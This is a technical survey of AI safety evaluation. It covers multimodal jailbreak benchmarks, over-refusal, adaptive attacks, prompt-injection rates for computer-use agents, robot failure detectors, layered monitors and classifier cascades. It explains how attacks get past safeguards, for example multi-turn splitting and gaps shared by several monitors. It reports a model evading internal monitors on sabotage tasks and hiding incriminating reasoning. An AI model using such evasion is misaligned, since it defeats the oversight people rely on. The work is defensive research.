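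GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied for the best model F1 on VLSU, at 74.6%, while individual human annotators reached 91.0%. The human figure is somewhat inflated because each annotator's own vote helped decide the correct label. Asking models to assess the image, the text and their combination step by step raised GPT-4o's F1 on the three-level task from 45.8% to 54.4%, but made practically no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

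Peng and colleagues' Uni-SafeBench tests models that can generate images as well as interpret them. In four of its seven tasks, the model answers a question about an image, with the harm in the image, the text, both, or only their combination. In the other three, the model generates an image, edits an image or writes a text. Across 2,939 harmful requests, open models that combine understanding and generation were less safe than models specialised in one or the other, especially when generating images.

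Peng and colleagues suggest that this is partly structural, because in many of the open models a separate component produces the image, which leaves the model no natural point at which to refuse. Harmful image editing was a problem even for closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. Like MMJailBench, Uni-SafeBench has no harmless controls. The researchers measured general ability on four other benchmarks, which would reveal a model that refuses almost everything but not one that refuses only requests that sound sensitive.

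### Suites of joint risk

Some suites focus on risks that come from combining an image with text. SIUO (*Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*) has 167 such cases, which test the model's response. MSSBench has 1,820 requests about 752 images, but image size often reveals the label.

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang et al., January 2026) reported that Qwen3-VL responded safely in 98.2% of SIUO cases, GPT-5.2 in 97.0% and Gemini 3 Pro in 95.1%. The suite is too small to rank the models, since Qwen3-VL's lead over GPT-5.2 is about two responses. The report concludes that models handle the kind of risk SIUO tests comparatively well.

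That conclusion is hard to reconcile with VLSU, where models correctly classified only 20% to 55% of joint-risk cases. One reason may be that giving a safe response is easier than giving the right label, because a cautious general answer is often enough. Another likely reason is that Ma and colleagues' judge, Qwen3Guard, reads only text. Without the photograph, it would have no basis for flagging cheerful serving suggestions for the spoiled food. Scores on joint risk should come from people or from a judge that receives the image.

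### Tests of over-refusal

MOSSBench measures how often a model refuses harmless requests whose pictures have some alarming feature, such as the toy gun beside the birthday cake.

The measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on how difficult the harmless cases are. In the CNRF study, Gemma 3 12B fully or partly refused about 20% of the MOSSBench requests. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao et al., 2026) tested the same model on translated requests from two text-based over-refusal tests, paired with newly generated images. The model refused 2.0% of the requests in English and Chinese and 5.3% of those in other languages. The judges and counting rules also differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the model finds the MOSSBench pictures much harder to recognize as harmless.

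HoliSafe's harmless requests are probably too easy to reveal much over-refusal, since every model refused fewer than 3% of them. On VLSU, instructing models to be helpful instead of harmless made Gemini 1.5 refuse less, but it made Qwen2.5-VL-32B worse on both borderline and unsafe requests. Qwen refused more of the borderline requests (30.7%, up from 23.4%) and fewer of the unsafe ones (57.5%, down from 71.2%).

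### Several languages

Lingua-SafetyBench contains 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages. Roughly half pair risky text with a neutral image, and the rest pair relatively innocuous text with an image that carries most of the risk. Averaged over seven families of open models, the attack success rate was 47.18% when the text carried the risk and 32.25% when the image did.

Neither this result nor HoliSafe's, which appears to be the opposite, shows that one modality is inherently more dangerous. The two halves of Lingua-SafetyBench contain different requests from different sources, so they may differ in difficulty. The comparison of image types is better controlled, because the researchers presented the same material as a picture, as writing in an image, or as both. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time with pictures alone, 35% with writing and 40% with both.

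Language made less difference on average. English had the lowest rate at 37.5% and Finnish the highest at 44.0%. Shi and colleagues then compared English and Chinese with the other eight languages:

| Risk carried by | English and Chinese | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Image | 34.4% | 31.7% |

They suggest that safety training covers English and Chinese better, which would explain the results for text. For images, a lower rate in another language may just mean that the model failed to understand the request. In one example, a model complied with a harmful request in English but misread the image in the Arabic version and gave an irrelevant answer. Such a model could become less safe in Arabic as its Arabic improves.

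The differences in the table are small compared with the errors of the judge, GPT-5, which agreed with human reviewers on 95.8% of English responses and 91.4% of Finnish ones. Qwen3-VL's larger gap is harder to attribute to judging errors. When the text carried the risk, the model's attack success rate was 23.8% in English and Chinese and 35.7% in the other languages. Earlier Qwen models had higher rates overall but a smaller gap, so safety improved faster in English and Chinese than in the other languages.

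### Audio and video

Four modalities can be combined in eleven ways: six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four. Omni-SafetyBench (Pan et al., 2025) tests models that take audio and video and respond in text. It presents the same harmful requests in different modalities. If a model refuses a request as text but complies with it as speech, the change of modality is the likely reason.

*Multi2AV-Safety* tests systems that generate video with sound. Its 11,024 attacks cover all eleven combinations of two or more input types (text, image, audio and video). Only 1,450 involve joint risk, where inputs that are harmless separately become harmful together. Another 7,224 mix harmful and harmless inputs, and in the remaining 2,350 every input is harmful. The attacks produced the intended harmful result in 91.7% of cases on the open generator LTX-2 and 34.0% on the commercial service Seedance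 2.0. Seedance's rate was 65.9% for text, audio and video together but only 5.5% for image, audio and video, so testing a single combination would have been misleading.

The suite doesn't cross its factors fully, which makes some comparisons difficult. For example, Qwen3-Omni caught 63.1% of attacks with two modalities and 55.2% of those with three, but the two groups contain different mixes of attacks. Direct attacks, which are the easiest to catch, make up 61% of the two-modality cases and only 47% of the three-modality ones. If Qwen3-Omni's recall for each type of attack had stayed the same, the change in mix alone would have lowered its overall recall by about 4 of the 8 points.

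Judging video with sound also proved too hard for models. The researchers first tried three model judges, but all three agreed on only 62.3% of outputs, and they sometimes missed harm that came from the combination of picture and sound. Three human experts then rated all 32,592 outputs, and all three agreed on 96.3%. The human ratings make the results more trustworthy, but few developers could afford to repeat them for every new version of a model.

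### Frontier models in January 2026

Ma and colleagues compared leading models on text, on images with text, and on image generation. The table gives the share of safe responses for images with text, averaged over four standard suites and three adversarial ones. All these models now have successors, and the comparison didn't include Claude.

| Model | Standard suites | Adversarial suites |
|---|---|---|
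| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 75.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.0% | 58.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.0% | 68.3% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher on the adversarial suites than on the standard ones, perhaps because a model can detect a well-known style of attack more easily than a subtle risk in an ordinary request. Its lowest score was 88.7%, on a standard suite of internet memes whose harm depends on cultural context.

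*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*, the web version of the study by Ma, Wang and colleagues, also gives worst-case results for text and image generation. Under attacks on text, the worst-case share of safe responses was 82% for GPT-5.2, 12% for Doubao 1.8 and 4% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The most effective attacks split a harmful goal over several turns. For image generation, the worst-case share was 54% for Google's Nano Banana Pro and 20% for ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Seedream refused more often, but when a request got past its filters, the images tended to be more harmful.

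### Fixed and adaptive tests

A fixed test uses a set list of cases, so testers can repeat it on every new version of a model and compare the results. In an adaptive test, a person or another model looks for failures in response to what the system does:

1. Start with a harmful goal and a first attempt.
2. Run the attempt and score the response.
3. Change the attempt, keeping whatever seemed to bring the response closer to the goal.
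4. Repeat until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

The adversarial image-text suites in the January comparison are all fixed lists. Because generating adversarial images was too slow and unstable, Ma and colleagues left out attacks that query the model repeatedly. They still think it reasonable to expect GPT-5.2 to resist such attacks. Its scores on existing attacks make that plausible but can't establish it.

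Even a fixed test gives some idea of how much persistence helps an attacker. MMJailBench tests 272 intents in 60 versions each, and GPT-5 failed in 346 of these 16,320 cases, or about 2%. The published spread in failure rates between intents was 13.3 percentage points, or 8 of 60 versions. If GPT-5 never failed on some intents, it failed on at most 8 versions of any other, so the failures must cover at least 44 intents. Otherwise, they cover all 272. Either way, an attacker who tried all 60 versions of each intent would have succeeded with at least 16% of the intents.

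A fixed list also can't include attacks invented after it was written, and newer attacks can produce much lower scores. Gemini 3 Pro responded safely to 90.4% of cases on the older MM-SafetyBench, but to 61.6% of the hard cases on VLJailbreakBench, one of the suites in the January comparison. VLJailbreakBench's developers used an adaptive search, in which models refined image-text attacks over several turns of dialogue, and saved the results as a list. Because that list is now fixed, model developers can train their models against it.

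Structured test suites can also miss combinations of factors. MMJailBench covers every combination of its own factors, but it doesn't vary the language or include audio, and a model might be vulnerable only when an unusual framing, a spoken request and a particular language occur together. An adaptive tester can try such a combination as soon as one part of it looks promising, without running millions of cases.

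Most of these suites also stop after one response. In an example from the January comparison, Gemini 3 Pro first refused a request but complied after the user claimed to have permission. A single-turn test would have recorded the refusal and counted the model as safe. Scripting the conversation in advance helps only partly, because the user's next message should depend on what the model has just said.

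The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester's skill and budget, so two models' results can be compared only if both models face the same search with the same number of attempts. A product can also do well on a fixed test and badly on an adaptive one, or the reverse if the search is weak.

Judge errors become more serious as well, because the search stops at the first response that the judge calls harmful. Suppose that a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is

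$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The search would then report a success for most goals even against a model that never gave harmful help, while a fixed test of single responses with the same judge would report a success rate of about 1%. Human reviewers should therefore check the successes from an adaptive search, which is usually practical because there are few of them. Harmful responses that the judge missed are harder to find, because reviewers must also read a sample of the failed attempts.

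## Monitoring models that act through screens and robots

A model that controls a computer or a robot can cause harm without writing anything harmful. A chat service can check a finished answer before showing it to the user. A monitor for an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, has to decide whether to allow each action before it takes effect, usually without knowing what the later actions will be.

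Harm can come from a single step, such as confirming a payment to the wrong account, or from a sequence of ordinary ones. Opening a confidential report, copying a page, starting an email and pressing "send" are routine office work, but together they can leak the report. A monitor that receives only the latest click cannot detect this, so it also needs the user's request and a record of the earlier steps.

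False alarms are more disruptive when a monitor checks every action, because each action is another chance to interrupt the task. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-action tasks. To interrupt only 5% of them, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% per action.

### One step of a computer-use agent

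Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space by deleting duplicate files. Each step has five stages, and a monitor can sit at any of them:

1. **Screenshot.** The agent's software captures the screen. A monitor can scan the image for hidden instructions before the model receives it.
2. **Reasoning.** The model works out what to do next. A probe can read its internal states, and a guard model can read any reasoning it writes out.
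3. **Proposed action.** The model outputs an action, such as a click at a particular point on the screen. Nothing has happened yet.
4. **Check.** A monitor compares the proposed click with the screenshot, the request and the earlier steps. It can allow the click, block it or ask the user.
5. **Execution.** The software performs the click and takes a new screenshot, which a monitor can check for unexpected results.

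The fourth stage is the last chance to prevent harm. A click's coordinates mean little without the screenshot, because a click at the same point might select a file or permanently delete it. The screen can also change after the check, for example when a dialog box appears under the pointer, so the software should confirm that the target is still there before clicking.

Google places checks at several of these points in its Gemini agent. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that classifiers scan web pages, emails and files before the planning model receives them. Another model evaluates proposed actions, and the agent is designed to get the user's explicit confirmation before taking high-impact ones. Fixed rules also restrict which links the agent can open and where it can send information. Because these rules don't depend on recognising an attack, they may still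 stop data from leaving if a hidden instruction gets past the classifiers.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning is less dependable than checking its proposed actions, because the agent can't do harm without proposing an action, whatever its reasoning shows. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors all external use of the model that involves tools. But Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

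### Instructions on the screen

A computer-use agent constantly takes in material written by strangers, and any of it may contain a prompt injection, such as an instruction on a web page for agents to forward the user's private messages.

Screenshots make these attacks harder to defend against. When an agent receives text from a tool, the software can at least mark it as coming from outside. A screenshot combines the user's own windows, operating system messages and an attacker's web page in one image, so the model has to judge from appearance where each instruction came from. A monitor that scans only a page's text can also miss writing inside a picture.

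The wording on a screen may not reveal an attack. "Click here to continue" appears on many harmless pages, and whether it is dangerous depends on where the button leads and what the user wanted. A monitor may also learn what known attacks look like rather than what they mean. This may have happened with the probe that Li, Fan and Zhuang trained on website screenshots.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes probes that inspect incoming material for injected instructions and a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. Some products combine the two in a setting called auto mode. An attack then has to get past both, although one that looks like a normal part of the user's work might well do so.

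### How often the attacks succeed

The July 2026 card for Opus 5 includes an adaptive test of graphical computer use. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan refined its attacks on 14 scenarios and made 200 attempts on each, or 2,800 per model. The table gives the results for models that reasoned before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
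|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 of 14 | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 of 14 | 1.46% | 4 of 14 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5's average attack success rate of 0.54% without the probes understates the risk in its one weak scenario. All of the roughly 15 successful attempts were on that scenario, where the attacker succeeded 7.5% of the time. The probes cut this to about 3.5%, so an attacker would need an average of 29 attempts instead of 13 but could still succeed.

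Anthropic also tested browser use in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 followed the injected instruction in 3.70% of attempts, and at least once in 11 environments. With auto mode, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true rate could still be as high as 0.23%, at 95% confidence. Attempts in the same environment are probably related, though, and counting each environment once raises that limit to 2.3%.

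Those attacks may also have been easier for auto mode to stop than attacks designed to get past it. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, testers developed the attacks in the September version of the browser test against the older Claude Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models.

A model's robustness in one setting does not reliably predict its robustness in another. Mythos 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in the desktop test but much worse in the browser test. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attack attempts in the browser succeeded against Mythos 5, compared with 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With auto mode, both rates fell to zero.

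The September card also gives results on a fixed benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan ran without safeguards specific to prompt injection. An attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% within 15. The 15-attempt rate was 4.1% for graphical computer use, 0.3% for coding and zero for other tools. But only five of all 7,124 runs succeeded, so the 4.1% is very uncertain.

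The pattern is still plausible, because Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, also had most of its remaining weakness in graphical computer use, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026).

Among models from other developers, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most robust in the September comparison, at 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most were between 24% and 53%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the Claude models ran with their standard blocking classifiers, while the others ran as publicly available services that may have had extra safeguards.

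Figures from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable either. Opus 5's rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% on the July version. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than Sol, but its overview gives no attack rates.

The risk from injected instructions depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate of a single attempt. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, followed instructions injected through a graphical interface in 17.8% of single attempts. By the 200th attempt, the figure was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, 200 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded in all of them, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

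Anthropic points out that real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and that repeated attempts make the attackers easier to detect. But an attacker can send the same email to many people. If an attack worked on 0.1% of agents, sending it to 100,000 of them would compromise about 100.

These attack rates don't measure how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. An operator choosing between safeguards would also need that figure, preferably for each task.

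### When the user is the attacker

An action monitor that checks only whether the agent is following its user won't stop a user who wants to do harm. Anthropic tests whether models refuse such users with 112 harmful computer tasks, such as unauthorised data collection. Without added safeguards, Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, while Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, refused 85.71%. Fable 5.1 was nevertheless more robust than Opus 5 to injected instructions.

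Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, but refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated. The card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Operators need to test for prompt injection and malicious requests separately, because progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

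### Detecting failures in robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs movements for a robot. Most research on monitoring these models is about detecting failures, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, and doesn't assume an attacker. Detectors mainly use three signals.

The first is the model's internal features. In SAFE, published in 2025, Gu, Ju and colleagues trained a small network on these features from successful and failed runs. At each moment, the network scores how likely the run is to fail. They tested it on three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST, in simulation and on real robots. They included tasks the detector had not been trained on, and found that the features contain signs of failure common to different tasks. A new task may therefore not need its own detector.

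The second signal is whether the robot's consecutive plans agree. Many robot models plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. If a model plans 16 movements and carries out eight before replanning, the last eight movements of the old plan cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. A large difference between them suggests that the robot is behaving erratically.

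A model can change its plan for good reasons, though. If it can reach round an obstacle on either side, one plan may go left and the next right. Sentinel, a detector that Agia, Sinha and colleagues published in 2024, therefore compares the whole range of plans the model might produce at each moment. If $P_j$ is the distribution of plans for the shared period at replanning step $j$, the score after $t$ steps is

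$$C_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} D(P_{j-1}, P_j)$$

where $D$ is a measure of the distance between two distributions. The sum lets repeated small inconsistencies trigger an alarm even if no single one is large enough.

A robot can also fail while following a consistent plan, as when it misses a cup but still moves its empty gripper to the shelf. To catch such failures, Sentinel's other detector gives recent camera images to a separate vision-language model and asks it whether the task is progressing. Together, the two detectors caught 18% more failures than either did alone. The robots ran on diffusion policies, an earlier kind of model that produces movements by refining random noise step by step, so the figure may not apply to current vision-language-action models.

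These signals also differ in how quickly they can give a warning. Reading internal features takes very little time, as with other probes, but querying a separate vision-language model takes longer. If the model takes two seconds to answer, an arm moving at half a metre per second can travel a metre before the warning arrives. The warning may be too late to prevent a collision but soon enough to stop the robot from repeating a failed grasp. The two-stage design of *TrustVLA* can reduce the delay by running more compute-intensive checks only on suspicious camera frames.

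Warning time is easy to overstate. If a study counts any alarm before the end of a failed run as a detection, an alarm counts even if it comes long after the robot has dropped the cup it was carrying. Failed runs also tend to last until the time limit, while successful ones end early, so a score that adds up over time can be higher in failed runs just because they are longer. It is better to compare runs at the same point in time, and to measure warning time from the alarm to the last moment when someone could still have prevented the failure.

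### Conformal alarm thresholds

A robot monitor may produce hundreds of scores during one run, and a threshold chosen for single moments could trigger a false alarm in almost every run. Conformal calibration sets the threshold for the whole run instead:

1. Collect $n$ successful runs that the detector has not used in training.
2. Find the highest score in each run, $M_i = \max_t s_i(t)$.
3. Choose the largest acceptable share of successful runs with a false alarm, $\alpha$.
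4. Sort the highest scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position $k$ as the threshold:

$$\tau = M_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 50 runs and a limit of 5%, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest of the 50 values. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined order. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens with probability $2/51$, or 3.9%. The method works for any distribution of scores, but a limit of 5% requires at least 19 runs.

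A single threshold can be too strict at some moments and too loose at others, because scores often rise during difficult parts of a task, such as a grasp. The developer can use further successful runs to estimate the normal score $\mu(t)$ and its normal spread $h(t)$ at each moment, then calibrate

$$M_i = \max_t \frac{s_i(t) - \mu(t)}{h(t)}$$

in the same way. The monitor gives an alarm when $s(t) > \mu(t) + \tau h(t)$. SAFE uses a time-varying threshold of this kind.

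The guaranteed false-alarm rate of 3.9% is only an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the developer might have collected, and for roughly one set in twenty, the true rate would be above 9%. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, for example when the robot moves to a room with different lighting or gets a task unlike those in the calibration runs. A detector that works on new tasks may therefore still need a new threshold for them.

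Calibrating a detector on successful runs limits only false alarms. A detector that produced random scores would meet a 5% limit on false alarms and catch almost no failures. To limit missed failures, the developer has to calibrate on failed runs and set the threshold low enough that nearly all of them score above it. This limit applies only to failures like the ones collected, and the resulting threshold may cause too many false alarms. If the detector's scores don't separate failed runs from successful ones well, no threshold will meet both limits.

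### Harm that raises no alarm

Slow drift is hard to detect with any of the three signals. If a robot arm moves slightly further off course with every plan, each plan still agrees closely with the last one, and a model monitoring recent images may report steady progress. Adding up the scores helps only if the drift makes them higher than in a normal run. A more direct check would be to compare the arm's current position with the one originally expected at that point in the task.

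A camera-based monitor also can't detect what the camera doesn't capture. A robot may knock over something behind it, or the object it is carrying may hide a person's hand. Monitors that rely on screenshots of computer-use agents have the same problem, since a screenshot of a tidied folder doesn't show that a deleted file was someone's only copy.

Finally, a robot can complete its task unsafely. If success means only that the cup is on the shelf, a run counts as successful even if the arm swung past someone's face. Such runs can then end up in the calibration set, so the monitor scores the movement as normal. Developers should label safety separately from task success, and limits on speed, force and distance from people should apply even when the failure score is low.

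## Combining monitors, counterfactual tests and test suites

Operators usually run several safeguards at once so that one can catch what another misses, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for it on the ground that no single safety technique is dependable enough. How much an extra safeguard helps depends largely on whether it misses the same cases as the others.

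### Shared misses

Suppose that two monitors each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their errors are independent, a harmful request gets past both 1% of the time. If the errors are positively correlated, it happens more often. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a correlation of $\rho$ between the misses:

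$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of monitor $i$'s results, with a miss counted as 1 and a catch as 0. When both miss rates are $p$, the formula becomes $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$. With miss rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, both monitors miss $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$ of harmful requests. The second monitor then stops 45% of the harmful requests that the first lets through, compared with 90% if their misses were uncorrelated.

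Monitors that work in completely different ways can have correlated misses, because some attacks are harder to detect than others. Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of the easy attacks, which make up 90% of the total, and 55% of the hard ones. Each misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, the fraction of attacks that both miss is $0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.55^2 = 3.25\%$, more than three times the 1% expected if their errors were independent across all attacks.

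Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different monitors missed the same dangerous actions. The test used 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, all written as text. One monitor was a set of 174 pattern-matching rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of monitors | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
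|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The figures for the two judges imply a correlation of about 0.43. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better, but only on the kinds of action the rules covered. On a separate set of actions, mostly involving cloud services, the rules missed 53%, so even if their errors were independent of the judge's, they would have let through about half of what the judge missed.

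A monitor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to what it adds to other monitors. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any panel of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions when used alone, but it caught two or three that each panel had missed.

The result also depends on how the tester counts actions referred for human review. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate was 1.4% if a referral counts as stopping the action and 9.8% if it doesn't. An operator with no reviewers should use the higher figure.

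Nobody adapted the actions in this test to the monitors, so an attacker who searched for gaps common to both would probably find more. In a multimodal system, one such gap is a type of input that neither monitor receives. For example, two monitors that accept only text will both miss a harmful request written inside an image, even if they were trained very differently.

### Blocking on either flag or on both

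An operator with two monitors can block a request if either one flags it, or only if both do. The table assumes that each monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and that one request in a thousand is harmful. In the correlated cases, the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, as do their false alarms.

| Rule | Errors | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
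| One monitor | | 90% | 1% | 8% |
| Either flags | Independent | 99% | 1.99% | 5% |
| Either flags | Correlated | 94.5% | 1.495% | 6% |
| Both flag | Independent | 81% | 0.01% | 89% |
| Both flag | Correlated | 85.5% | 0.505% | 14% |

Requiring both monitors to flag an input can greatly reduce false alarms if their errors are independent, but most of that benefit disappears if both tend to flag the same harmless images, such as medical scans or toy guns. To detect this, developers need to measure shared false alarms as well as shared misses.

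A fair test compares a pair of monitors with the better of the two at the same false-positive rate, because lowering a single monitor's threshold also raises recall. The pair can do worse, as happened with the cascade that Zhang and colleagues built from a probe and a safety pass.

### Testing the assembled system

Estimates from separate tests also leave out how safeguards affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a text model from 2023, and attacked them separately and together. One safeguard, a guard model, provided almost all the protection, cutting the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. The other six together allowed 57% of attacks to succeed, whereas the separate tests had suggested 47%. The best of the six allowed 65% by itself.

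The full system also refused more harmless requests than expected from the separate tests, 83 out of 100 instead of 60. For 23 of the refused requests, no safeguard had caused a refusal by itself. Two of the safeguards together caused refusals that neither caused alone. Both change how the model generates its answer, one by adding a system prompt and the other by taking a vote over altered copies of the request.

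Four of the seven layers added almost no protection, each letting through at least 96% of 800 adversarial prompts without changing the model's answer. The absolute figures come from an old and weakly protected model, but any system can be tested the same way, by attacking the complete pipeline and also running harmless requests through it.

### The cost of a cascade

A cascade runs an expensive monitor only on requests that a cheap one has flagged. If the first stage costs $c_1$ per request, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $e$ of the traffic, the average cost is

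$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In one of Anthropic's cascades, the first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore costs on average $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$ times as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for $0.33/0.43 \approx 77\%$ of that cost. Passing on fewer requests could save at most the remaining 23%, so a cheaper first stage is the better way to cut costs.

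The second stage can't catch harmful requests that the first doesn't pass on. If the first stage passes on 95% of harmful requests and the second has 90% recall, the cascade catches 85.5% of them if the two stages' errors are independent, and never more than 90%. The operator therefore sets the first stage's threshold low and accepts many false alarms there, since each one only triggers a second check.

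### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Anthropic developed its cascades. The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier system checked requests and responses separately, and testers found ways to make each look harmless on its own. Anthropic replaced it with an "exchange classifier", which reads the response together with the request while the model is still writing. The remedy for joint risk in an image and a text is the same, which is to check the two together.

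The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the earlier system, so Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front of it. In the final version, a linear probe on Claude's internal states does the first check. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

In the table, a serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

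| System | Relative cost | Serious attacks found | Attempts by testers | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and response | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The probe itself uses almost none, so the average compute is roughly 0.055 times that of the second stage, compared with 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This is the eightfold saving Cunningham and colleagues report for this step. Some of the earlier savings came from a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier, which had already cut compute by a factor of three without cascading.

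The flag rate of 0.05% comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them. Of every million requests, about 55,000 reached the second stage and 500 were flagged. Some of the 500 may have been real attacks, so the false-positive rate could be lower than the flag rate.

The probe may work well with the classifier because the two make different errors. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier testing, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, and the combination stopped more attacks than either alone. The researchers used the same data to choose how to weight the two scores, which slightly favours the combination, though equal weights did almost as well.

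People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, for rewards of up to $35,000. They found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work, and none that got detailed answers to all eight questions. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder than its predecessors. If it had been as vulnerable per attempt as the first system, and attempts were independent, testers would have had a 12% chance of finding at most one serious attack.

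Cunningham and colleagues mention no images or audio in their account of the testing, and the target questions all concerned one group of dangers. The results therefore don't show how well the cascade handles a request that is harmful only when combined with a picture. The first stage is the main concern, because if the probe gives such a request a low score, the classifier never receives it.

### Dividing an error budget between stages

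An operator may want a statistical limit on how much harm gets through the whole cascade. The conformal thresholds for robot monitors limit false alarms, and conformal risk control extends the idea to other average error rates. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone screens, uses conformal risk control to find the loosest threshold that keeps the expected rate of executed harmful actions within a limit, such as 1%.

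Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a version for question-answering cascades in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*. Every accepted answer comes from exactly one stage, so the total rate of accepted errors is the sum of the stages' contributions. A developer can therefore divide a total limit $\alpha$ into a limit $\alpha_k$ for each stage.

The same sum works for a safety cascade, where a harmful request gets through either because the first stage doesn't pass it on or because the second stage clears it. Suppose that $m_k$ of $n_k$ harmful test cases get through at stage $k$. The stage passes if

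$$\frac{m_k + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha_k$$

Adding one to both the number of errors and the number of test cases has the same effect as including an extra case that the stage gets wrong, which corrects for the limited sample. If the operator allows 5% of harmful requests through, with 3% at the first stage and 2% at the second, and tests each stage with 199 cases, the first stage may let through at most five, since $(5+1)/(199+1) = 3\%$. The second may let through at most three. The 5% limit holds even if the stages' errors are correlated, because the method adds error rates instead of multiplying them.

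The test cases here are all harmful so that the monitor's miss rate is measured as a share of harmful requests, not of all traffic. If only one request in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that never flags anything lets harm through in just 0.1% of all traffic, which would meet a 1% limit.

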